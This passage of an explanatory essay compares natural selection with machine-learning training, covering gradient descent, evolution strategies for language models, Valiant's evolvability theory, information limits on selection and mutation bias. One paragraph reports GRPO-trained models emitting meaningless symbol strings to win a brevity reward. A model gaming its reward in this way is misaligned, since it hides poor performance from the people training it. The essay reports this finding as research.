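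| Noise *ξ* | Chance, as in genetic drift | None | Chance in the choice of data |

Newton's method uses curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, to set the step size. For the earlier error (*θ* − 3)², the downhill force at *θ* = 0 is 6 and the curvature is 2, so the step is 6 / 2 = 3, which reaches the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moved only to 0.6.

Adam, a common method for training neural networks, keeps a running average of recent slopes, which supplies the momentum, and another of their squares. It divides each step by the square root of the second average, so a steady slope of 600 moves a parameter about as far as a steady slope of 6. In Lande's equation, by contrast, a selection gradient a hundred times as steep produces a change a hundred times as large. Frank's formula can describe both because it places few restrictions on *M*.

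Frank says that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis". It is the Price equation with the covariance term rewritten as *Mf*, the transmission term as *b*, and noise added, so no observation could contradict it either. It is still useful as a notation because it shows where methods differ. For instance, an engineer can choose *M*, while in nature it depends on the variation in a population. But prediction requires further claims, such as that the *G* measured in this generation will be much the same in the next.

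The common notation can also make evolution and Newton's method look more alike than they are. Frank interprets *M* as inverse curvature in both, but the curvature is that of the performance surface in Newton's method and that of the distribution of traits in evolution, where Frank counts a narrow distribution as highly curved. A population may have very little variation in a direction in which fitness would keep rising for a long way. The two kinds of curvature coincide under special assumptions, such as when the weight of each possible *θ* rises exponentially with its performance. CMA-ES, a search program modelled on evolution, is designed to adjust the spread of its candidates to suit the performance surface, whereas the variation in a natural population may not suit it.

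### From mutation and selection to gradient steps

Some people make the stronger claim that natural selection is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent under certain assumptions. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a small random batch of training examples at each step, which makes the steps noisy.

The argument starts with a single parent whose genome is a list of numbers. The parent produces one exact copy of itself and one mutant, and one of the two survives to become the next parent, with the fitter one more likely to survive. In an example with two numbers, the genome can be pictured as a position on a map, where fitness rises by 1 per unit north and does not change from east to west. Each mutation moves the genome by 0.1 north, south, east or west, with equal probability. The mutant's chance of beating the copy is 52.5 per cent if it lies to the north, 47.5 per cent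 if it lies to the south and 50 per cent if it lies to the east or west.

Successful mutations to the east and west cancel out on average. Northward ones succeed slightly more often than southward ones, so the average successful mutation is (0.525 − 0.475) × 0.1 / 2 = 0.0025 to the north. This is the direction of the gradient. More generally, suppose mutations have variance σ² in every direction and a small fitness advantage *s* raises the chance of winning from ½ to ½ + *ks*. The average successful mutation is then 2*k*σ² times the gradient. This resembles Lande's equation for traits with equal variance and no covariance.

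The proof assumes that genomes are continuous, that mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, and that the fitness of each genome never changes. It also assumes that there is no recombination and that each mutation takes over the population or disappears before the next one arises. The last two assumptions can be relaxed for a large population that mixes its genes thoroughly, as long as mutations do not alter one another's effects and the population does not split into species. Each tiny mutation then spreads or vanishes according to its own effect on fitness, and the sum of the successful ones again points uphill on average.

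Real populations violate these assumptions. If some mutations are more common than others, the average step no longer follows the gradient, as happened with the birds' beaks. If fitness is frequency-dependent, the fitness landscape changes as the population evolves, so AlphaGo's self-play is a better comparison than ordinary gradient descent.

Even in the idealised model, the steps can differ in size from those of gradient descent. In gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, a slope 100 times as steep gives a step 100 times as long. In the model, the step is limited because a mutant's chance of winning cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the chance follows the usual S-shaped logistic curve, which gives the percentages above, a slope 100 times as steep makes the average step only 20 times as long, or 0.05. Adam also changes the size of its steps, and the choice between Adam and simpler methods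 affects both how fast a network learns and which solution it reaches, so the difference could matter even if it isn't fundamental.

The noise in stochastic gradient descent also differs from the model's mutations, which are equally likely in every direction, because it reflects patterns in the data. If each training example pushes two parameters either both up or both down, a random batch of examples also tends to move them in the same direction. A model with varying environments could produce correlated noise, but someone would have to show that it was the same as the noise in stochastic gradient descent.

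The derivation shows that a process that only compares competitors can follow a slope without calculating it, but its assumption that mutations favour no direction nearly guarantees this result. Under that assumption, the gradient is the only direction that stands out, so any average movement has to lie along it. If that is enough for equivalence, a great many search methods are equivalent to gradient descent, including some that behave very differently in practice.

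### Evolution strategies for language models

Experiments can test whether methods that follow the same slope on average also reach the same solutions. Evolution strategies are a family of training methods that use selection instead of calculated gradients. A common version makes *N* copies of a network, adds random noise to the parameters of each and scores the copies on a task. It then updates the original network:

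*θ* → *θ* + *α* × average of (score × noise),

where *α* is the learning rate and the scores are relative to the average copy. The network therefore moves towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that did harm.

Researchers long doubted that this could work for large language models, which have billions of parameters. Earlier experiments had needed 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used only 30 copies to train seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. It compared this method with two gradient-based forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and then uses gradients to make the better answers more likely.

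The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The smallest model went from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent with evolution strategies but did not get beyond 0.5 per cent with either of the other methods. Evolution strategies did better even though Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for them throughout and tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model.

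Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, without directly rewarding correct ones. In some runs, the model trained with GRPO produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this in the reported runs, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this kind of trick scores well only within a narrow range of parameters, so most of the noisy copies around it would score badly and evolution strategies would not settle there. This explanation is plausible, but they have not yet tested it directly.

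Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, examined the solutions themselves. They trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about short texts, with 200 training examples for each. When they trained it on one task at a time, 300 steps of evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four, but by only 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points, so the very large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found on Countdown does not seem to be general. In a second experiment, Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of evolution strategies for each.

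| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, trained on that task alone (100 steps for evolution strategies) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Distance from the original parameters after Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Parameters almost unchanged after Countdown | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| General knowledge after all four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |

The two methods reached almost the same accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the model's parameters 87 times as far, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. Hoy and colleagues also found that models with parameters between the two solutions performed about as well as the solutions themselves, so the two solutions are far apart on the same broad plateau.

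Why did evolution strategies move the model so far? Most changes to so many parameters hardly affect the score. In those directions, differences between the copies' scores are mere chance, and the model wanders at random. Hoy and colleagues show that the expected squared distance of such a random walk is

*α*²*Td* / *N*,

where *T* is the number of steps and *d* the number of parameters. With *α* = 0.00075, *T* = 100, *d* = 4 billion and *N* = 30, this comes to 7,500, so the distance should be about 87. After 400 steps and all four tasks it should be about 173, and Hoy and colleagues measured 173.00. Almost all of the movement was therefore the equivalent of genetic drift, and a tiny remainder was enough to learn the tasks.

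The wandering caused a loss of general knowledge, and it also made a second model lose much of what it had learned first. That model scored 37.4 per cent on Countdown after training on it, but only 20.3 per cent after training on the three other tasks. With GRPO, its Countdown score rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent. However, Hoy and colleagues ran this test only once, and in the first model evolution strategies preserved the ability to follow instructions better than GRPO did. How much each method changed the model's behaviour on other tasks also varied widely between runs.

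These experiments are only indirect evidence about natural selection. Gradient descent had already trained every model before the comparison, and evolution strategies merge all the copies into a single network after each step, so there are no competing lineages. But the experiments show that two methods can follow the same gradient, perform equally well and still produce different networks.

### What an identity of update rules transfers

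Some results follow from the form of the update alone, so they hold for any process with that form. Examples are the investor's guarantee and the rule that a type at zero frequency, or a hypothesis at zero probability, stays at zero. Other results need further assumptions. With enough evidence, Bayesian learning will usually single out the right hypothesis, but only if that hypothesis was among those considered from the start and the evidence keeps coming from the same source. The equivalent conditions for a lineage are that the best type already exists and that the environment, including the lineage's competitors, stays the same. Similarly, gradient descent reliably reduces error only because the error function stays fixed, whereas a fitness landscape often changes.

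The equations also don't describe what the changing numbers do. In Frank's formula, *θ* can be the depth of a beak or a parameter in a language model, and the formula is the same whether or not the result has goals. The shared update rule therefore doesn't justify drawing conclusions about trained AI from the fact that people do not pursue genetic fitness. Such an argument has to compare what selection and training changed, and under what conditions.

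## What evolution can learn, and how fast

Natural selection works with far less information about what went wrong than neural network training does, even where the two share an update rule. Training gives a network a separate correction for each of its parameters, while a lineage receives only differences in survival and reproduction. Computer scientists have studied which functions can evolve in a reasonable time with so little information, and population geneticists have studied how much information selection can add to a genome in each generation.

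### Valiant's theory of evolvability

Darwin's explanation of the eye depends on a path of small improvements. In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Valiant (2009) gave a mathematical form to the question of which mechanisms have such a path and when a population can follow it without extraordinary luck.

He starts with a target function, which gives the best response to every combination of conditions that an organism might meet. The conditions could be the presence or absence of *n* proteins in a cell, and the response could be whether to make another protein. An organism's actual responses form a second function, *r*. Its performance is its average score over the conditions it meets, with 1 for each right response and −1 for each wrong one:

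performance = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*).

Here *f* is the target, *x* is a combination of conditions, and *D*(*x*) is how often that combination occurs. The target and the organism's response each take the value 1 or −1. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.

Each organism has a neighbourhood of possible mutants. Since populations are finite, Valiant allows this neighbourhood to grow only as a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*². With 50 proteins, *n*² is 2,500, while the number of combinations of proteins is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Selection estimates each mutant's performance from a limited sample of experiences. If some mutants beat the current organism by at least a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none do, the organism either stays as it is or is replaced by a mutant that performs about equally well.

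A class of functions is evolvable if, from any starting point, this process gets within *ε* of perfect performance on any target in the class with high probability. The numbers of generations, mutants and experiences must all be polynomial in *n* and 1/*ε*.

### A class that can evolve and one that cannot

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions, rules such as "respond if and only if A, B and C are all present", are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. A mutation may add a condition to the current rule, remove one or swap one for another. With *n* possible conditions, this gives about *n*² mutants.

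Suppose that the target is A, B and C, and that the organism at first always responds. The right response is "no" in seven cases out of eight, so almost any restriction helps, even an irrelevant condition D. One possible path is:

| Current rule | Share of cases it gets wrong | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always respond | 7/8 | −0.75 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and D | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1/8 | 0.75 |
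| A, B and C | 0 | 1 |

Each step brings a detectable gain. Longer rules are harder to learn because their conditions rarely all hold at once, which makes the gains too small to detect. But a rule that almost never calls for a response is easy to approximate with a shorter one. The proof uses a million experiences per mutant to distinguish a gain of 0.02 from no gain.

Parity functions, by contrast, cannot evolve under the same conditions. A parity rule calls for a response if and only if an odd number of the proteins in some set are present. Suppose the set is A, B and C, and an organism uses the rule for A and B. The organism responds correctly only when C is absent, which is exactly half the time. Every other wrong set also gives the correct response half the time. An organism that has all but one of the proteins right is therefore no fitter than one that has them all wrong, and only the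 exact set has higher fitness.

Choosing mutants more cleverly does not help. For any function an organism could compute, the squares of its performances on all 2*ⁿ* parity targets add up to 1, so the function can reach a performance of 0.1 on at most 100 of them. With 50 proteins, there are about a million billion possible targets, and on nearly all of them the function would give the organism no detectable advantage.

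Parity functions are nevertheless easy to compute, and a computer can learn them quickly from individual examples. For example, if A alone is present and the right response is "yes", A must belong to the set. Valiant acknowledges that parity functions look biologically unnatural, and counts this in favour of his theory, since we would expect organisms not to depend on mechanisms that cannot evolve.

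### Learning from total scores

In 2008, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that Valiant's model of evolvability is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries, according to *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011). In such a query, the learner proposes a function and finds out roughly how well it agrees with the target on average.

The restriction is like that on a student who takes a long test many times and learns only her approximate total mark. She can change some answers and see whether the mark goes up, but she is not told which ones were wrong. An ordinary learning program is like a student who gets the marked test back. In the broader statistical query model, the student could also ask for other summaries, such as how many of the long questions have the answer "yes", but these would still not be enough to learn parity.

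This seems a fair picture of natural selection. A bird's successes and failures all combine into how many offspring it leaves. If it starves in winter, it does not pass on a record of which decisions were mistakes, and its relatives' genes do not change in response to those mistakes.

Kanade also reports Feldman's later results on linear separators, rules that add up weighted evidence and respond if the total passes a threshold. If the process has to work however often each combination of conditions occurs, linear separators are not even weakly evolvable, meaning that selection cannot reliably do noticeably better than chance. But this depends on how fitness rewards partial success. Feldman found that linear separators can evolve under any distribution of conditions if responses are graded, the penalty rises with the square of the error, and the cases are not too close to the threshold. A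 plant that produces slightly too little of a toxin may do better than one that produces none, and selection can act on that difference.

The equivalence describes what evolution could learn with a suitable genetic system. Feldman's proof uses a representation and a set of mutations chosen to suit the learning task, but a species has to work with the ones it has. The basic theory also assumes a fixed target and does not cover frequency-dependent selection, although later work extends it to slowly moving targets. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), who built a genetic algorithm to simulate the model, describe the theory as largely untested by experiment.

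### Early limits on information per generation

Even when a target is evolvable, the polynomial number of generations needed to reach it may be very large. Another way to measure evolution's speed is by how many bits of information selection can add to a genome in one generation. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, gives the simplest argument. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection keeps one child in eight. Choosing one in eight conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the essay takes 3 bits per generation as the limit. This assumes that genes alone determine which children survive. If luck plays a part, selection conveys less.

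The geneticist Motoo Kimura published a more careful calculation in 1961. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists him among the first to treat selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment. When a variant with an initial frequency of *p* takes over a population, Kimura counts this as log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a variant that starts as one copy in a million adds about 20 bits. For the variant to take over, selection has to remove the individuals without it. In a simple model, these losses, summed over all generations, come to ln(1/*p*) times the size of the population, whether selection is strong or weak. That is about 14 times the population in this example, and about 0.69 times the population per bit in general.

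Kimura estimated that a species can tolerate losing about a fifth of its population to such replacements in each generation, which allows 0.2 / 0.69 = 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, that comes to about 140 million bits over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The figure depends on his estimate of the tolerable loss and on the assumption that the losses from separate replacements add up. If one death can remove several harmful variants at once, the same losses can yield more bits.

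Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) reached a similar figure with a different argument. He argued that the selection pressure on any part of the phenotype limits how fast the genetic information expressed in that part can grow, typically to a small fraction of a bit per generation. Worden intended the limit to cover sexual populations too, but he derived it in a deterministic model, which leaves out chance differences between runs of evolution.

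### MacKay's comparison of asexual and sexual populations

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay obtained a result that appears to contradict Worden's. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation, but it can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation if the variation comes from recombination.

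The square root comes from the spread of fitness among offspring. Suppose *G* is 10,000 and each site is good in half the population, independently of the others. The average individual has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good sites. Recombination then reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can add nearly as many. At this pace the population gets almost all its sites right within a few hundred generations, while an asexual population that gains about one bit per generation needs thousands.

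These rates assume that the sites contribute independently to fitness, that selection ranks individuals without error, and that the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance. If a variant is useful only together with others, recombination can separate them, as in the earlier two-gene example.

Sex also lets a population tolerate more copying errors. In MacKay's models, selection can remove about one new error per genome per generation in an asexual population, and about √*G* in a sexual one. If each site mutates with probability *m*, the largest genome that selection can maintain has about 1/*m* sites without sex and 1/*m*² with it. At a mutation rate of one in 10,000, these limits are about 10,000 and 100 million sites. An addendum to the online essay reports that simulations of a sexual population did not match the tighter limit the essay had argued for. In one simulation,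 by Wei Dai, the amount of information the population could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as MacKay's result suggests.

### A bound for whole populations

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They define genetic information by comparing evolution under selection with evolution by mutation and chance alone. If an outcome *u* has probability *ψ*(*u*) with selection and *φ*(*u*) without it, the information is

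*D* = Σ *ψ*(*u*) log₂ [*ψ*(*u*) / *φ*(*u*)].

If a site in the DNA would hold any of the four letters with equal probability by chance, and selection guarantees one of them, selection adds 2 bits of information. Weaker selection adds less. Raising a variant's probability from 50 per cent to 90 per cent, for example, adds 0.53 bits. On this definition, a genome may contain far less information than it could store, because much of its sequence might have turned out differently if evolution had run again under the same conditions.

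Hledík and colleagues prove that the information in the state of a population can grow in one generation by at most

*k* × *N* × *C*,

where *N* is the population size, *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents of each offspring, and *C* is the cost of selection. This cost measures how much fitness varies. It is the average of log₂(relative fitness) over parents, with each parent weighted by its expected number of offspring. Suppose half of the population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half 0.9. Then *C* is 0.0072 bits, and a population of 1,000 can gain at most 7.2 bits without sex and 14.5 with it.

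The factor *N* helps explain why the argument from 16 children fails as a general limit. That argument counts selection within only one family, but selection occurs in every family. In an asexual population, most of this selection has no lasting effect, because everyone eventually descends from a single lineage and the useful variants in the others disappear. Recombination prevents much of this loss.

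The bound covers several standard models of finite populations. It also applies to genotypes and phenotypes, because neither can hold more information than the state of the population. A large population may accumulate much less information than the bound allows. Hledík and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of fitness variation, selection adds and maintains the most information when it acts weakly on many sites. Many real traits have this genetic basis.

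All these figures measure how far selection has moved a population from where chance would have left it. A lineage could acquire many such bits and still be no better prepared for new conditions.

### How useful variation could evolve

Biologists also use "evolvability" for a lineage's capacity to produce useful variants. Evolving this capacity seems to require foresight, which selection lacks. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry proposed an answer from learning theory. A learning system has no data from the future either, but it can do well in new cases that share a structure with past ones. They argue that selection can store such structure in the way genes regulate one another during development.

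For example, suppose that the activity of genes A and B can range from −1 to 1, and that some environments favour 1 for both while others favour −1 for both. In the first kind of environment, a population has reached 0.5 for both genes. A mutation then links the genes so that each adds a tenth of its own activity to the other's, and both rise to 0.55, which is closer to the optimum. In the second kind, where both have reached −0.5, the same link moves them to −0.55, again closer to the optimum. A mutation that raised A by 0.05 would help in the first kind of environment but do harm in the second.

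The link therefore spreads because of its immediate benefits, as long as the population usually has time to adapt after the environment changes. As such links grow stronger, a single mutation can move both genes together, in a direction that was often useful in the past. This is similar to Hebbian learning in neuroscience, in which connections strengthen between brain cells that are active at the same time.

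Kouvaris and colleagues tested the wider analogy with simulated gene networks in *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017). The networks evolved in environments that favoured bodies built from several modules. Each module could take alternative forms, but the environments favoured only some of the possible combinations. The study examined whether the evolved networks could readily produce combinations that selection had never favoured.

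Without further constraints, the networks tended to overfit, reproducing the particular bodies that had succeeded before at the expense of new combinations of the same parts. Kouvaris and colleagues then tried biological counterparts of methods that reduce overfitting in machine learning. Environmental noise and a suitable rate of environmental change both helped. So did a fitness penalty for regulatory connections, especially one that led networks to lose the connections they did not need. With fewer connections, a network could not easily link every part of the body to every other, and was more likely to capture the modules.

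The simulations show that selection without foresight can improve the supply of variants for new environments, but only if those environments share the structure of the old ones. Kouvaris and colleagues built that shared structure into their test and chose a form of network and a penalty that suited it. The simulations don't show how often real organisms meet such conditions.

### Selecting networks for how well they learn

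Evolution can also give animals brains that learn quickly within their lifetimes. Midler and Vazquez (2026) studied this possibility in small neural networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They posted a preprint in May 2025, and eLife published the paper with reviews in August 2026.

Each network in the simulation inherits a set of starting weights, trains briefly by gradient descent and receives a fitness score based on how well it then performs. The best networks have offspring, which inherit their parent's weights from before training, with random noise added. Offspring don't directly inherit what their parent learned, but selection can favour starting weights that help a network learn. Biologists call this kind of influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

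In one task, the networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Their performance did not improve over 4,000 generations, each of which allowed only 100 passes through the data. But when Midler and Vazquez let the networks train for longer, those with 4,000 generations behind them needed an average of 148 passes to reach the required accuracy, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history. The 100-pass limit may have hidden this improvement.

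The evolved networks also learned distinctions in a different order. Ordinary networks first learned to separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, and only later to separate birds from fish, while the evolved networks learned all these distinctions at once. In a second task, the evolved networks had to balance a pole on a moving platform. They kept the pole up for only about 5 time steps, no better than untrained networks, although their movements matched those of successful networks more often than chance. Midler and Vazquez did not report testing whether the evolved networks learned this task faster.

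The eLife reviewers doubted how much of this was due to selection. One asked for a comparison in which networks train briefly, receive noise and repeat the process without selection, because the reviewer suspected that the method might amount to many short bouts of training in a row. That cannot be right if the method works as Midler and Vazquez describe, because offspring inherit the weights their parents had before training.

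The comparison is still needed because some or all of the effect might come from accumulated mutation. The starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, 4,000 generations of noise would add up to a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4,000, or about 0.63. Larger starting weights can by themselves change how fast a network learns and in what order.

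A second reviewer pointed out that earlier researchers had used much the same method. This reviewer also suggested that the evolved networks might simply represent all items as very different from one another, which would make the items easy to tell apart but discard their similarities. The first reviewer added that evolution prepares animals for a range of tasks, whereas these networks evolved and trained on only one. The speed of the evolved networks is therefore not yet good evidence that selection gave them a bias that would help with new problems.

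### The regress of inductive biases

Even if selection can improve how organisms vary and learn, evolution can't acquire all its inductive biases from experience, because learning a bias also requires a bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends the no free lunch argument to this case. If every possible sequence of problems is equally likely, solving any number of them gives no information about the next. A learner that treats whole problems as data points therefore faces the same difficulty as one learning from the data within a single problem.

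A toy model of evolution shows how selection can produce perfect memory without any generalisation. An infinite population of creatures faces one input a day, a number from 0 to 18, and each creature's genes fix its answer to every input. Only creatures whose answer equals the input survive. If the population starts with all possible sets of answers in equal shares and the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, the survivors answer those three correctly, but their answers to every other input are as varied as before. When a new input arrives on the fourth day, only one in 19 survives, or 5.3 per cent, the same share as on the first day.

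To see how much this result depends on the equal shares, suppose instead that one creature in a million follows the rule "answer with the input", the rest are as before, and the input is new every day.

| Day | Share that follows the rule, at the start of the day | Share that survives the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 71.2% | 72.7% |
| 7 | 97.9% | 98.0% |

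A very weak initial bias is therefore enough, because selection multiplies the favoured group 19-fold each day relative to the rest. But the bias must be towards the right rule. If the environment rewarded a different rule that agreed with the group's rule on 4, 8 and 11, the favoured group would die as soon as the two rules disagreed.

The model also has no mutation, but adding it would not help if each mutation replaced one answer with another at random, since the answers to new inputs would remain evenly spread. Mutation can help if genes encode a procedure instead of a list of answers. A mutation that turns "add 1 to the input" into "add 0" corrects all 19 answers at once, including answers to inputs that no ancestor ever met. The generalisation then comes from the relation between genes and behaviour, which the mutations did not create. This relation is an inductive bias because it makes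 some sets of answers much easier to reach than others.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that no realistic population would start with equal shares. They suggest that even before life began, molecules could arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions that need only a simple circuit would have been more common. Selection could then add information about the environment for later generations to build on. In this account, the regress ends in physics and chemistry, which determined what the first variants were like.

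That explains where a first bias could come from, but not why it should suit the world. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for accessible methods, meaning those that a short program can specify using information already at hand. Their ideal predictor, a version of Solomonoff induction, considers all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if it already contains extra information about the data. No computer can run the ideal predictor in full. The guarantee is also only comparative, so in a sufficiently unfavourable world even the best accessible method would predict badly. The success of early life therefore also depended on the contingent fact that some of the variants chemistry made common worked beyond the conditions in which they first survived. They may have done so because the same physical laws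 shaped both the molecules and their surroundings.

Evolution can revise its inductive bias, and may have replaced most of the original one, but it must have started with some bias. Each revision also has to start from the variants that existing genes and development happen to produce.

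## Biases in the variation that selection receives

Selection can act only on variants that exist, so an uneven supply of variants may affect what evolves. Suppose a bird species evolves longer beaks over many generations. A particular mutation that lengthens beaks may occur unusually often (mutation bias), development may turn many different mutations into longer beaks and few into shorter ones (developmental bias), or long-beaked birds may leave more offspring (selection). Mutation bias and developmental bias are both arrival biases, because they affect which variants appear, and how often, before selection acts on them.

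The best-studied mutation bias concerns swaps among the four chemical letters of DNA, A, C, G and T. A swap between A and G or between C and T is a transition, and any other swap is a transversion. Each letter can undergo one transition and two transversions, so if all swaps were equally likely, a third of them would be transitions. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) reports a share of about 54 per cent in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Mammals and birds have a further bias at CpG sites, where a C comes directly before a G. In mammals, transitions are about ten times as frequent there as elsewhere.

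### Mutation pressure and the order of arrival

For much of the twentieth century, most evolutionary theorists thought that biases in variation could not steer adaptation. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) explains that the classical theory assumed populations already contain plenty of variation, so mutation matters only by slowly converting one existing variant into another. Suppose half of a population carries a variant with an advantage of 1 per cent. Selection raises its share by about 0.25 percentage points in one generation. If the variant mutates into its rival once in 100 million copies, mutation lowers its share by half a millionth of a percentage point. The effect of selection is 500,000 times as large. Mutation could compete with selection only if mutation rates were about as large as selective advantages.

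In 2001 the biologists Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus replied that this calculation leaves out how variants first appear. If neither of two useful mutations exists yet, the one that occurs more often will probably arise first, and it may take over before the other appears. The mutation rates need only be unequal, not high. *Constructive neutral evolution* reverses the classical argument by pointing out that the order of arrival matters because new mutations are rare.

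For a numerical example, take a population of one million in which each individual carries one copy of a gene. Mutation A would give an advantage of 0.02 and occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per copy. Mutation B would give an advantage of only 0.01 but occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁸. Even a useful mutation usually disappears by chance while it has few carriers, and its probability of taking over is roughly twice its advantage. The rate at which a mutation arises and then takes over is

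*R* = *N* × *μ* × *π*,

where *N* is the population size, *μ* the mutation rate and *π* the probability of taking over.

| | Mutation A | Mutation B |
|---|---|---|
| Arises on average once every | 1,000 generations | 100 generations |
| Chance of taking over once it has arisen | 4% | 2% |
| Arises and takes over on average once every | 25,000 generations | 5,000 generations |

B therefore takes over the population five times as often as A, although A is twice as advantageous. The tenfold bias in arrival outweighs the twofold bias in selection, even though both mutation rates are far smaller than the selective advantages. Arrival bias can thus lead a population to the less fit of two beneficial variants, as well as decide between equally fit ones.

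The result depends on mutations being rare. In a population of ten billion, A would arise about ten times each generation and B about a hundred times. If we ignore chance losses, ten copies of A would grow to half the population in about 1,050 generations, while a hundred copies of B would need about 1,850, so A would win, much as the classical theory predicts.

B's lead may also be temporary. If A would still help after B has spread, the population can acquire both, and the bias affects only which comes first. The bias has a lasting effect if B makes A useless or harmful, since the population may then end up on a different fitness peak.

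### Experiments that change the mutation bias

The most direct test is to change which mutations occur and see whether adaptation changes too. Couce and colleagues exposed 192 populations of *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some populations came from a strain whose defect produces mostly transitions, and others from a strain whose defect produces mostly one kind of transversion. In the gene where most resistance mutations occurred, each strain tended to become resistant through the kind of mutation its defect made common.

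*A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution* used a more precise intervention. Two strains of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, had lost the ability to swim. One strain adapted through the same single-letter change more than 95 per cent of the time, while the other used changes in several genes. The experimenters suspected a hotspot, a place in the DNA that mutates unusually often, so they altered nearby letters without changing the protein. The first strain stopped relying on that one change when they removed the hotspot, and the second began relying on it when they added the hotspot. Because the protein was unchanged, a difference in fitness is an unlikely explanation. A follow-up, *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, found that populations can miss fitter solutions when a hotspot makes another one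 quick to reach.

Engineered strains and hotspots are extreme cases, but ordinary differences in mutation rate can matter too. MacLean and colleagues grew 284 cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with the antibiotic rifampicin and found 35 different resistance mutations. Mutation rates varied 30-fold among the 11 they measured. All the mutations were so advantageous that their chances of taking over differed only about twofold. As the formula predicts, how often a mutation evolved depended mainly on how often it occurred, and the two that evolved most often had only middling fitness.

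Sane and colleagues found that the effect of a bias also depends on a population's history. They engineered strains of *E. coli* whose single-letter mutations ranged from 97 per cent transitions to 98 per cent transversions. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that reversed the natural bias toward transitions had access to more beneficial mutations, while exaggerating the bias cut the number by up to tenfold. A plausible reason is that *E. coli* has long sampled transitions heavily and has already used many of the beneficial ones. Transversions remain less explored, so a reversed bias can speed up adaptation for a while.

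### How closely adaptation follows mutation rates

In *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions* (2022), Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues measured how much mutation bias influences adaptation in three species. They collected thousands of cases in which a single-letter mutation had changed a protein during adaptation. The cases from baker's yeast and *E. coli* came from laboratory experiments, and those from *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, came from drug-resistant infections in patients. They compared these cases with mutation rates from separate studies, so the comparison was not circular.

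Proteins are chains of amino acids, and each amino acid corresponds to one or more codons, groups of three DNA letters. The model predicts how often adaptation changes a codon *c* into one for a different amino acid *a*:

expected number of changes ∝ *f*(*c*) × *μ*(*c*, *a*)^*β*.

Here *f*(*c*) is how common the codon is in the genome and *μ*(*c*, *a*) is the rate of the mutations that produce the change. The exponent *β* measures the influence of mutation. If *β* is 0, mutation rates make no difference. If *β* is 1, doubling the rate of a mutation doubles its frequency among adaptive changes.

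| Species | Adaptive changes | *β* (95% confidence interval) | Correlation of predicted and observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 713 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.21) | 0.68 |
| *E. coli* | 602 | 0.98 (0.71 to 1.25) | 0.41 |
| *M. tuberculosis* | 4,413 | 0.85 (0.31 to 1.37) | 0.16 |

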